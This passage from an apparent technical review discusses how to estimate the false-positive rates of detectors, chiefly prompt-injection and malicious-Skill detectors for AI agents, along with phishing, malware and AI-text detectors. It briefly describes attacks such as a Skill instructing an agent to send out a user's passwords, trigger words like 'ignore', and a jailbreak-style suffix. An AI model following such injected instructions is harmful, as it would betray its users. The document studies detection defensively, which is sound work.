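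Removing directions did the most harm. The loss came from the particular directions chosen, since removing 16 random ones changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average. About 9.2% of the detector's weight vector, measured by its length, lay within the 16 chosen directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. Some of these directions seem to help identify both the dataset and the attack. Removing the chosen directions raised recall on LLMail-Inject by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4.

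The study's author cautions against blaming the shortcut features for the gap. Removing all 14 shortcut features identified on Llama changed the average AUROC on left-out mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, presumably because other features carried much the same information. It is therefore unclear whether particular features explain the loss on left-out datasets, though the loss itself is well established. Developers can't count on deleting a suspicious feature to stop the false alarms.

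A different classifier, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for benign and malicious prompts, had a lower FPR than the probe on all five benign datasets. On Enron, its FPR was 7.3% instead of 17.4%. But it caught only 34% of the LLMail-Inject attacks, compared with 71% for the probe. None of these methods adds the kinds of benign input that the training data lacks, such as harmless email or hard negatives.

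### Malicious skills for AI agents

False alarms rose far more in a benchmark with less varied benign data. AI agents can install Skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and other files. A malicious Skill might tell the agent to send its user's passwords to a stranger. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public collections, removed duplicates and contradictory labels, and kept 7,505 malicious Skills and 2,235 benign ones.

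Their best learned detector is a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, that scores a Skill by the words and word pairs in its main instruction file. They trained and tested it on three different splits of the data:

| What training leaves out | Malicious Skills caught | Benign Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random Skills | 1,448 of 1,501 (96.5%) | 42 of 447 (9.4%) |
| Whole families of similar malicious Skills | 1,420 of 1,501 (94.6%) | 39 of 447 (8.7%) |
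| Three whole sources | 802 of 839 (95.6%) | 340 of 545 (62.4%) |

On new sources, the detector raised more false alarms but its recall did not fall, so measuring recall alone would have missed the problem. Keeping similar malicious Skills together made little difference, so near-copies of attacks don't explain the good results on the random split. Wang and colleagues did not group similar benign Skills, so near-copies of those could still have improved those results.

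Only two of the three left-out sources contain benign Skills:

| Source | FPR, random split | FPR, source left out |
|---|---|---|
| ATR Skill Security Benchmark | 11 of 97 (11.3%) | 293 of 455 (64.4%) |
| SkillFortifyBench | 0 of 14 (0%) | 47 of 90 (52.2%) |

With 0 false alarms in 14 Skills, the 95% upper limit on the FPR is about 19%, so the second starting point is imprecise, though still far below 52%. The two columns also rest on different Skills and differently trained detectors. Wang and colleagues warn that the columns do not measure the causal effect of an unfamiliar source, because the sources differ in several ways at once, including how people built and labelled them.

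ATR's benign Skills seem somewhat harder to recognize as benign than most. SkillFortify, a scanner with fixed rules, flagged 60% of them, compared with 45% of all benign Skills in the benchmark. But this difference can't explain why the learned detector flagged only 11% of ATR's benign Skills when it had trained on other ATR Skills.

The composition of the training data is a more likely explanation. Without the three sources, about 80% of the training Skills were malicious, and 97% of the benign ones came from a single collection, SkillTrustBench. A detector could do very well on such data by learning to recognize SkillTrustBench's benign Skills and flagging nearly everything else. On new sources, it would then catch most attacks but also flag most harmless Skills, which is roughly what happened.

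Wang and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. They removed seven kinds of stock phrase that attack generators had left in the text. This changed 1,771 of the files, but the FPR on left-out sources stayed at 62.4%. They also discarded malicious Skills at random until the classes were the same size, and the FPR fell to 43.3%. Part of that drop came from trading false alarms for missed attacks, since their published scores imply that recall fell from 95.6% to about 87%.

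Two of the scanners tested had false-positive rates of just 1.1% and 0.6% on the left-out sources, but they caught 2.5% and none of the malicious Skills, respectively.

### Forecasting the FPR on a new source

Developers often have to estimate a detector's FPR before they have any target traffic. They can do this with source hold-out. With K benign sources, they train K detectors, leaving a different source out each time, and measure each detector's FPR on the source it has not seen. The mean of these rates estimates the FPR that the same training procedure would give on a new, similar source.

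The best direct test of such forecasts comes from medicine. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) used 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. Ordinary cross-validation consistently overestimated how well a classifier would do on a new source, even when the data came from several sources. Forecasts from source hold-out had almost no bias, but they varied more. Leinonen and colleagues measured overall classification performance, not false alarms, so their result supports source hold-out but doesn't show how accurately it forecasts an FPR.

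That variability is easy to overlook because each rate may be based on thousands of prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the probes flagged 6.8% of the 40,922 prompts from five benign sources. If those prompts were a random sample of future traffic, the 95% interval would be 6.8% plus or minus about 0.2 points. But the uncertainty is about the rate on a new source, and there are only five sources to estimate it from. The mean of their five rates is 6.5%, and the usual interval for a mean of five values runs from below zero to about 15%. An FPR can't be negative, and the formula doesn't suit five skewed values well, but the interval gives a fair idea of how uncertain the mean is.

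Even that interval may be too narrow, because the five probes share most of their training data and their errors are therefore not independent. Ordinary cross-validation has the same overlap, and *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) explains that the variance of cross-validation results has no unbiased estimator.

For a developer, the highest of the five rates, 17.4%, is often more useful than the mean. If a new source is as likely as each of the five to have the highest FPR of all six, the chance that its FPR exceeds 17.4% is one in six. With K sources the chance is 1/(K + 1), so reducing it to one in twenty requires 19 benign sources. The assumption is generous, because public datasets are not a random sample of the kinds of text that a detector will meet.

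Listing every source's rate is also useful, because developers often know something about their future traffic. The 17.4% rate on Enron is more relevant than the mean to a company building an email assistant, while one building a chatbot for general questions could reasonably expect something nearer the rates on Dolly and OpenOrca. Wang and colleagues left out four sources of Skills one at a time and got false-positive rates of 50%, 63%, 76% and 93%. They didn't average these results because the sources differ so much in their mix of labels. An average would hardly matter here, since even the lowest rate is far too high for use.

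### When the forecast is too hopeful

Holding out a dataset tests a detector on new data only to the extent that the dataset differs from those used for training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign prompts shared between benign datasets. Copies of a held-out dataset's prompts can therefore remain in the training data, although the study says that holding out whole datasets eliminates this leak. As a result, the false-positive rates on benign datasets are probably somewhat too low.

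Sources can also share a method without sharing any text. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of harmful requests, and their activations are unusually similar. The probe's accuracy on the two was 71.1% when the study left them out of training one at a time and 44.6% when it left out both. Leaving out all five benign datasets together raised the false positive rate on them from about 6% to 9.5%, although this also removed nearly three quarters of the benign training data.

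The 95.6% recall that Wang and colleagues report may be inflated for the same reason. Most of the malicious Skills in their left-out data come from SkillHarm, and about 42% of SkillHarm's malicious Skills belong to structural families that also occur in SkillSafetyBench, which stayed in the training pool.

Developers can guard against this by first removing duplicates across all sources and then leaving out related sources as a group. A classifier that predicts each prompt's source can help find the groups. If it can't distinguish two sources, they should probably count as one observation.

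Choosing the threshold can also leak information. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the best threshold for a left-out mixed dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so a threshold picked using that dataset's scores will give results that a new source wouldn't match. In the same study, when the threshold was set to give an overall FPR of 0.4% on the left-out benign datasets, recall on indirect injections was 20.5%, down from 66.7% at the default threshold of 0.5. Setting that threshold also required scores from the left-out data, which a developer facing an unknown source wouldn't have.

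### When the forecast is too gloomy

The finished detector will train on all the sources, while each detector in the test trains on all but one. This difference hardly matters when there are many sources of similar size, but it matters a great deal in Wang and colleagues' data, where leaving out SkillTrustBench removes 1,643 of the 2,235 benign Skills. The detector trained without SkillTrustBench had an FPR of 76%, but it learned from fewer than 600 benign examples, so that result is weak evidence of how a detector trained on all of them would perform.

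Leaving out a wholly benign source also raises the malicious share of the remaining data. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) studied this effect in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, where one example is left out at a time. Removing a benign example slightly raises the malicious share of the training set, and models tend to predict close to the training average, so the benign example scores slightly higher than it should. A malicious example scores slightly lower for the opposite reason. Pooling the scores from all the runs therefore gave an AUROC that was too low. On random data, where a fair test gives 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23.

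Leaving out a whole dataset shifts the class balance more. Without Enron, the malicious share of the data in *When Benchmarks Lie* rises from 47% to 52%, and without the largest wholly malicious dataset it falls to 41%. But that study gave the two classes equal total weight in every training run, which should cancel most of the effect. Even without this weighting, leaving out Enron would raise a logistic-regression score of 0.45 only to about 0.50, so it would create false alarms only among emails already close to the threshold. When Austin and colleagues repeated four published medical analyses, correcting the bias raised the AUROC by 0.005 to 0.021, much less than the drop from 0.996 to 0.912.

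They correct for this by also removing an example of the opposite class from the training set, so that the class proportions stay the same in every run. Developers who hold out whole sources can do the equivalent by discarding random examples from the larger class or by weighting the classes.

A public dataset may also differ more from the training data than a service's real traffic does. If a service never receives email, the 17.4% false alarm rate on Enron overstates its problem. Correcting the training data won't reveal this; the service would need a sample of its own inputs.

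## What should a benign corpus contain, and do hard examples cure the problem?

Medical researchers ran into the problem of narrow benign data decades ago. The first trial of a diagnostic test often compares patients who clearly have the disease with healthy volunteers. Doctors then use the test on people with undiagnosed symptoms, many of whom have a different illness that affects the same marker. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, argued that tests often disappointed in practice because their trials had covered too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, a fault researchers call spectrum bias.

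One example is carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood. In an early study, 35 of 36 patients with bowel cancer had high levels of it, and healthy people did not. Later studies found high levels in people with liver disease or inflamed bowels, and normal levels in many patients with early cancers.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured the size of such effects in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, which covers 184 studies of 218 tests. They summarised each test's accuracy by its diagnostic odds ratio,

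DOR = [TPR / (1 − TPR)] / [FPR / (1 − FPR)],

which is higher for better tests. Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group gave ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical populations (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). Suppose that a study with a separate control group reports a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, for a ratio of 171. Dividing by 3 gives 57. If the TPR really is 90%, the FPR in ordinary patients is then 13.6%. Part of the error may lie in the TPR instead, because the sick patients were unusually clear cases too.

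*Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) looked at 487 studies and found an even larger factor, 4.9, for those that compared severe cases with healthy controls. But the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so this result alone is compatible with no effect.

### Random negatives and look-alikes

For a detector, healthy volunteers correspond to benign inputs picked at random, and patients with similar illnesses correspond to hard negatives. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, compared the two on a task that has nothing to do with attacks. A program called a matcher sees two company names from US federal contract records and decides whether one company owns the other. A false positive is a link between unrelated companies. After choosing thresholds on separate validation pairs, Gupta got these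 false-positive rates:

| Unrelated pairs | Exact match | Shared words | Similar spelling | Shared three-letter strings | MiniLM (neural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Share a distinctive word | 1.0% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Share an index key | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

The last row is closest to real use. The full list of companies contains 6.5 billion possible pairs, too many to compare, so a working system first uses an index to select pairs that have something in common. Most random pairs therefore never reach the matcher. Random pairs also don't help in choosing a matcher, because all five have an FPR of 0.0% on them. On pairs that share a distinctive word, the worst matcher has 6.5 times the FPR of the best.

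Look-alikes can differ from genuine examples in a way that makes the task too easy. In an early version of the benchmark, the genuine links joined a subsidiary to its parent, but the unrelated pairs consisted of two subsidiaries. Parent companies often had no address in the records, so a classifier could separate the two classes by checking whether both companies had one. It reached an F1 of 0.88 on links between companies with unrelated names without learning anything about ownership. Gupta fixed this by pairing each subsidiary with the parent company of another corporate family.

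### What makes a corpus representative

A benign corpus should contain every kind of benign input the detector will receive. Its developers should know each kind's share of the traffic so they can weight the false-alarm rates correctly. The examples should come from several independent sources, be recent enough to resemble current traffic, and not be copies of one another. Someone should also have checked that they are benign.

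Covering every kind of benign text is the hardest of these requirements, because nobody can list all the kinds in advance and it isn't obvious which will cause false alarms. Shire and Kim tested their prompt-injection detectors on benign text from four specialist fields. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs flagged none of the medical questions, 0.4% of the computer code and 1.2% of the financial questions, but 25.2% of texts from the European Court of Human Rights, which few developers would have thought of as hard negatives for prompt injection. A neural detector, DistilBERT, also flagged about 25% of the legal texts on average, although the rate varied a lot between training runs.

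Duplicates can make a corpus look larger and easier than it is. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own detector for AI agents that use external tools. The detector allows a text, blocks it or refers it to a person. Of the 5,000 texts in their corpus, 27% were surplus duplicates. Removing these raised the FPR only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.2%, with referrals counted as flags.

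A less obvious kind of copying had a much larger effect. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had enlarged the corpus by placing existing texts inside a few fixed wrappers that imitate an agent's tool calls. They always used the same wrapper for benign texts and used different ones for attacks. The detector flagged 21.2% of 747 benign texts without the wrapper but only 3.2% of the same texts inside it. On distinct texts without wrappers, its FPR was 21.1%, nearly double the headline figure. They had also used this corpus to develop the detector, so its FPR on new data may be even higher.

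### People missing from the corpus

A corpus can cover the right kind of document and still leave out some of the people who write it. For example, in *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

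Many such detectors relied on how predictable a text is to a language model. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false-alarm rate fell to about 12%, even though a machine had now edited them. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays raised their rate to about 57%.

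Later work suggests that this bias can be avoided. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, built detectors from a carefully sampled set of essays for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. The detectors were nearly perfectly accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. This is good evidence that including the right writers helps, but only for essays from the same exam. Thorat and Caines's new essays included some by students in South Korea, but the published false-positive rates don't separate these from the rest.

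Shire and Kim's prompt injection benchmark contains only single messages in English, so it doesn't measure false alarms on other languages or on longer conversations.

### Training on live data

A detector of malicious software packages can catch far fewer of them in realistic data than in a standard benchmark. PyPI is the public repository from which Python programmers download shared code, and attackers sometimes upload packages that steal passwords or install other malware. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues trained a detector on MalwareBench, a 2023 collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign packages. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 95% of the malicious packages in the benchmark's test data but only 68% of those that appeared on PyPI over 80 days in late 2024.

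They then added data from those 80 days to the training set and tested the detector on 37 days of new uploads from spring 2025. They also tried adding disguised versions of known malware. The thresholds allowed an FPR of at most 1%:

| Training data | Malicious packages caught | Benign packages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 147 of 216 (68%) | 798 of 91,608 |
| Benchmark and live data | 167 of 216 (77%) | 786 of 91,608 |
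| Benchmark and disguised malware | 153 of 216 (71%) | 792 of 91,608 |
| Benchmark, live data and disguised malware | 180 of 216 (83%) | 781 of 91,608 |

False alarms hardly changed because the thresholds held them near the limit, so the improvement appeared as higher recall. The detector trained only on the benchmark would have needed a lower threshold to catch as many attacks, and that threshold would have flagged more benign packages.

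The comparison doesn't show which part of the live data helped. The data contained newer malware as well as newer and more varied benign packages, and either could have raised recall. It also wasn't a representative sample of PyPI. Montaruli and colleagues kept only packages with a SourceRank score, a measure of a package's standing, of at least 8, the median for benign packages, to avoid including unnoticed malware. This makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out many obscure packages, which might be the ones that look most like malware. The restriction applied to the training data, while the test used all the new uploads.

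A detector can also raise fewer false alarms on a new benign population than on the old one. At the threshold that flagged 10% of benign uploads to PyPI, the final detector flagged 46 of 1,596 package releases that a large software company used, or 2.9%. Established packages presumably look less suspicious than the average upload. The releases came from 584 packages, so the sample contains fewer than 1,596 independent examples.

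### Tests made of hard examples

For prompt injection, the best-known early test of hard negatives is NotInject, from *InjecGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It consists of 339 harmless sentences, each with one to three words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". Several leading detectors had an FPR of about 40% or more on these sentences. Li and colleagues warned that NotInject might underestimate the problem on realistic prompts from varied fields, because they built it around trigger words.

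Shire and Kim's PIDS-Bench tests this more directly, with 1,472 benign prompts on security and related subjects. They wrote 600 of these themselves, in eight families such as security education, attack analysis and role-play. The other 872 come from three public collections. A filter selected them by topic, such as system prompts or instructions, without regard to whether any detector flagged them. Shire and Kim trained three of the seven detectors themselves and took the other four off the shelf. At a threshold of 0.5 or the detector's default setting, the results were:

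| Detector | F1 on ordinary test data | FPR, curated prompts | FPR, external prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs (own) | 0.966 | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| DistilBERT (own) | 0.983 | 48.4% | 46.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (own) | 0.988 | 48.1% | 31.4% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 41.0% | 8.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 77.3% | 82.5% |
| PromptGuard 2 (general safety) | 0.539 | 22.3% | 10.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B (general safety) | 0.569 | 9.7% | 23.7% |

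Three of the seven detectors had higher false-alarm rates on the external prompts than on the curated ones, which were meant to be the worst case. A single set of hard examples can also be misleading in the other direction. ProtectAI's detector flagged about 43% of NotInject and 41% of the curated prompts, but only 8.3% of the external ones. The two safety classifiers had fairly low false-alarm rates partly because they flagged few prompts of any kind, including fewer than half of the attacks.

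False-alarm rates varied just as much across the external sources. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M (a collection of real users' conversations), 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly. The training data included paraphrases of other OpenAssistant and Dolly prompts but nothing from LMSYS. Style may also matter, because a language model had rewritten all the benign training prompts, while the LMSYS test prompts were left as users typed them. A developer who used only Dolly as external test data would have seen little sign of the problem.

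Shire and Kim also tested whether a better threshold would solve the problem. For each of their own three detectors, they found the threshold that gave the lowest external FPR while keeping F1 on ordinary test data at 0.95 or more. The lowest rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for the word-based classifier and 27.7% for DistilBERT. The neural detectors' figures are averages over five training runs, and no run got below 12.3%. All these figures are optimistic because Shire and Kim used the external prompts to choose the thresholds.

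The result depends on the demand for a high F1. Even with no false alarms, an F1 of 0.95 requires a recall of about 90%. When Shire and Kim dropped this requirement and chose a threshold using the stress prompts themselves, DistilBERT could reach an FPR of 5% on the whole set with a recall of 79%, a balance some operators might accept.

These percentages do not estimate the FPR of a deployed detector. Shire and Kim stress that they designed the sets to provoke false alarms, and that predicting that rate would require knowing how common such prompts are in use. If 1% of a service's benign traffic resembled the external prompts, DeBERTa-v3's false alarms on that traffic would add about 0.3 percentage points to the overall FPR.

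### What added hard negatives achieved

The obvious remedy is to train on hard negatives. Shire and Kim added 419 curated benign prompts about security to the training data, none of which appeared in the tests, and trained the two neural detectors again. The averages over five runs were:

| Detector | Hard negatives added | FPR, curated prompts | FPR, external prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | None | 48.1% | 31.4% |
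| DeBERTa-v3 | 419 | 0.1% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | None | 48.4% | 46.1% |
| DistilBERT | 419 | 1.2% | 39.0% |

False alarms on curated prompts almost disappeared. On external prompts, DeBERTa-v3 didn't improve measurably, and DistilBERT's improvement could be due to differences between training runs. The combined false positive rate over all 1,472 prompts fell by about half for both detectors, so a developer who looked only at that rate would have thought false alarms had fallen by about half on both kinds of prompts.

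The likely explanation is that the added prompts resembled the curated test prompts in style as well as subject. The detectors could then learn to treat that style as harmless without learning to distinguish a discussion of an attack from an attack. This would be another coverage error, because the corpus would lack hard negatives from other sources.

More examples of the same sort didn't help. Shire and Kim repeated the experiment with 100, 200, 300 and 419 hard negatives, and the external FPR showed no downward trend for either detector. The curated hard negatives therefore failed to carry over to other prompts. Whether a larger or more varied set would do better remains open, since they did not try more than 419 or use hard negatives from the external collections. Training with the hard negatives left F1 on ordinary test data unchanged but slightly lowered it on the four specialist fields,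 from 0.960 to 0.947 for DeBERTa-v3 and from 0.889 to 0.862 for DistilBERT.

The external false alarms suggest what to collect. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1% of external prompts that contained explicit instructions such as "act as a…" or "imagine you are…", compared with 24.7% of the others. The difference also appeared within a single part of the LMSYS data (62.7% against 38.3%), so it doesn't just reflect differences between collections. People often ask chatbots to play a role for harmless reasons, so a benign corpus needs many such requests in the words of real users. Wording doesn't fully explain the false alarms, because a prompt's source still made a difference after Shire and Kim allowed for wording.

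Doing well on hard negatives doesn't guarantee a low FPR on ordinary inputs either, because the prompts that look difficult to a person aren't necessarily the ones a detector misclassifies. Zhang and colleagues also tested MTK on harmless prompts with alarming words, like a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake. On Llama-2, it flagged only 2% of these, but in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests it flagged 23.6% of the benign ToxicChat prompts.

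### Wrong labels in the benign class

Some false alarms are correct detections of attacks mislabelled as benign. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read a random eight of the 143 texts labelled benign that their full detector flagged and a simpler set of rules didn't. One was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system, followed by the kind of text string that attackers add to get past safeguards. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which a service may forbid but which isn't a prompt injection. Four were ordinary questions, such as how to repair a cracked pipe. Eight texts are too few to estimate how common wrong labels are.

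If a fraction e of a "benign" set consists of attacks, the detector's measured FPR is

(1 − e)·FPR + e·TPR.

If 1% of the examples labeled benign are actually malicious, a detector with a TPR of 90% and a true FPR of 0.1% will have a measured FPR of about 1%, ten times the true rate. Developers therefore need extremely accurate labels to verify a very low FPR. The same errors add only 0.6 percentage points to the measured FPR of a detector with the same TPR and a true FPR of 30%.

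Wrong labels can't explain the high rates in PIDS-Bench. A second person relabelled 200 of its hard prompts without seeing the original labels or any detector's output, and disagreed about whether the prompt was benign in only one case. An error rate of 2.8%, the upper limit of the 95% interval, would account for about two of the 31 percentage points on external prompts. Attacks mislabelled as benign raise the measured FPR on average if the detector flags them more often than it flags benign inputs. Shire and Kim say that wrong labels in a benign set can only raise the measured FPR, but an attack that the detector misses counts as a correctly allowed benign input and lowers the rate slightly.

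During tuning, attacks mislabelled as benign do a different kind of harm, because the reward penalises detectors for catching them. The effect is greatest when developers discard any rule that fires on the benign set, as Saul and colleagues did with their malware rules. A single malware file in that set would eliminate every rule that correctly detects it.

Correcting the measured FPR takes little work if reviewers check only the benign examples that the detector flags, since only those count as false alarms. But a reviewer who knows that the detector flagged a text may be more likely to call it an attack. Ransohoff and Feinstein also warned about this bias and argued that doctors should establish the true diagnosis independently of the test result. Developers can do the same by mixing flagged and unflagged examples and hiding the detector's verdict from the reviewers.

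## How can the false-positive rate be estimated before launch from a sample of the traffic?

Even a carefully assembled benign corpus is a guess about the inputs a detector will receive. If the service is already running, developers can use a sample of its real traffic instead. What they can learn from the sample depends mainly on whether people have labelled it.

### Counting false alarms in a labelled sample

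Suppose that a finished detector flags x of n benign inputs picked at random from the target traffic. The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every FPR that this result doesn't rule out. At 95% confidence, its upper end is the rate p at which x or fewer false alarms would have a chance of only 2.5%:

Σᵢ₌₀ˣ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025.

The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the false-positive rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many false alarms as were observed. With 3 false alarms in 3,000 inputs, the measured false-positive rate is 0.1% and the interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%.

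A developer who only wants to show that the FPR is below some limit can ignore the lower end and put the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. To support a claim that the FPR is below 0.1%, they need about this many benign inputs:

| False alarms found | Benign inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

The first row is the 3/n rule again. It gives the smallest sample that could be enough, but a good detector will often fail a test that small. If the true FPR is 0.05%, the chance of no false alarms in 3,000 inputs is only 22%. With 20,000 inputs, the test allows up to 12 false alarms, and the same detector would pass about 79% of the time.

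The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. Real traffic often contains thousands of messages that one customer's software built from the same template, and the detector will probably flag all or none of them. Developers can reduce this problem by taking only a few inputs from each customer, then weighting the results by each customer's share of the traffic.

Reviewers can avoid labelling 20,000 inputs by concentrating on the flagged ones. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a sample with 200 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations for each category of harm. Flagged conversations were far rarer in production (the base rate for harassment was 0.88%), so the study weighted its results to match. It used the weights to count disagreements between labels, but they also work for false alarms. If reviewers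 found that 40 of the 200 flagged conversations were harmless, and the detector flagged 0.88% of all traffic, false alarms would make up 0.88% × 20%, or about 0.18%, of the traffic. Without the weights, they would seem to make up 40 of the 1,200 sampled conversations, or 3.3%.

### Conformal thresholds

The exact interval applies to a threshold that developers have already fixed. They can also use a labelled benign sample to set the threshold, and a conformal threshold does this with a guarantee:

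1. Fix everything else about the detector.
2. Collect n benign inputs that played no part in tuning, and score them.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold, where α is the target FPR and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
5. Flag any new input that scores above the threshold.

With n = 200 and α = 5%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 190.95, so the threshold is the 191st smallest score. Nine of the 200 calibration inputs score above it.

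The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new benign input and the 200 old ones are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new input is then equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags the new input if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/201, or just under 5%. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

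This 5% is an average over the calibration sets a developer might draw. Any one set gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low. For n = 200, the actual FPR lies between about 2.4% and 8.4% in 95% of cases, and it has a 45% chance of exceeding 5%. The spread in the watermarking experiment described earlier was almost the same.

A developer who has promised to keep the FPR below 5% may want more than an average. Neyman–Pearson classification aims to catch as many attacks as possible while making it unlikely that the FPR exceeds α at all. One way to do this is to choose a higher-ranked calibration score. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, the chance that the FPR exceeds α is

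Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ,

and the developer picks the smallest k that brings this below a chosen risk, such as 5%. The two rules compare as follows, assuming that no two inputs have the same score:

| | Conformal | Neyman–Pearson, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for n = 200, α = 5% | 191st smallest score | 196th smallest score |
| Average FPR | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Chance that the FPR exceeds 5% | 45% | 2.6% |
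| Smallest usable n for α = 5% | 19 | 59 |
| Smallest usable n for α = 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The price of the stronger guarantee is a higher threshold, which misses more attacks. With more calibration data the two thresholds move closer together.

### A test on phishing emails

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared conformal thresholds with more common methods on 39,935 public emails. Of the unwanted emails, 29% were phishing and 71% were spam. Three language models gave each email a suspicion score. The researchers trained BERT, a small model, on part of the data, and asked two general models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for a probability.

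The target was an FPR of 1%. The ordinary method set the threshold on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails, and the conformal method used 2,000 other legitimate emails. Both were then tested on 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted emails:

| Model | FPR, ordinary threshold | FPR, conformal threshold | Recall, ordinary threshold | Recall, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
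| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Bista and colleagues trace the ordinary method's failures to coarse scores. Claude gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, while BERT gave 1,176. With so few values, hundreds of emails share a score, so a small change in the threshold can raise the FPR from 0.8% to 4.0%. Two standard ways of making scores behave more like probabilities didn't change the results for Claude or GPT-4o, because neither can separate emails with the same score.

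Chance in the validation set can't explain Claude's 4.0% false-positive rate. At that rate, the threshold would have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 validation emails, but a 1% limit allows only 17. Perhaps the ordinary method flagged emails that scored exactly at the threshold, while the conformal method let them through. If so, much of the conformal method's benefit came from not flagging those ties, which a developer could do without conformal methods.

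The conformal threshold kept GPT-4o's FPR within the target but cut its recall by more than a third. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for this use. In a separate test where the model's answers varied randomly, averaging three scores for each email gave 73.2% recall at a 0.5% FPR, compared with 28.5% for a single score.

They also varied the size of BERT's calibration set. With 100 emails, the FPR averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so a single set of that size could easily give an FPR above 1%. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points, which is probably a little low because the random sets all came from the same 2,000 emails and overlapped heavily.

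When the source of the legitimate email changed, the guarantee no longer applied. With a threshold set on Enron emails, BERT had an FPR of 2.1% on emails from SpamAssassin, another public collection. With a threshold set on SpamAssassin, GPT-4o had an FPR of 1.7% on Enron. Three other combinations stayed below 1%. BERT had trained on both collections, so its result shows only the effect of setting the threshold on too narrow a source. The FPR could be higher on a collection that was also missing from training.

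Such a change can raise the average FPR of a conformal threshold to at most α + ε, where α is the target FPR and ε is the total variation distance between the old and new benign inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the shares of the two populations that fall in any one group of inputs. The bound is weak when the target is strict. For example, if a new kind of input makes up 1% of benign traffic and α is 0.1%, the FPR could be about 1.1%, eleven times the target.

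Calibration data from a live system can be biased even when it comes from the right service. Companies often label an email legitimate because an earlier filter let it through and nobody complained. The resulting sample lacks the legitimate emails that the earlier filter blocked. If the new detector also gives those emails high scores, the threshold will be too low.

### Running the detector silently

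Developers can learn a lot from traffic that nobody has labelled. They run the detector on live inputs, record what it would have flagged, and let everything through. The share of traffic it flags is

q = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR,

where π is again the malicious share. Rearranging gives

FPR = (q − π·TPR) / (1 − π).

The TPR on real attacks is unknown, but it lies between 0 and 1, so the FPR lies between (q − π)/(1 − π) and q/(1 − π). If the detector flags 3% of traffic and at most 0.1% of traffic is malicious, the FPR is between about 2.9% and 3.0%. Nearly all the flags must be false alarms, because there aren't enough attacks to account for them.

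A busy service can measure q almost exactly, since a silent run covers millions of inputs without labels. The sample also contains the service's own mix of languages, topics and lengths, so developers don't have to list the kinds of benign input beforehand.

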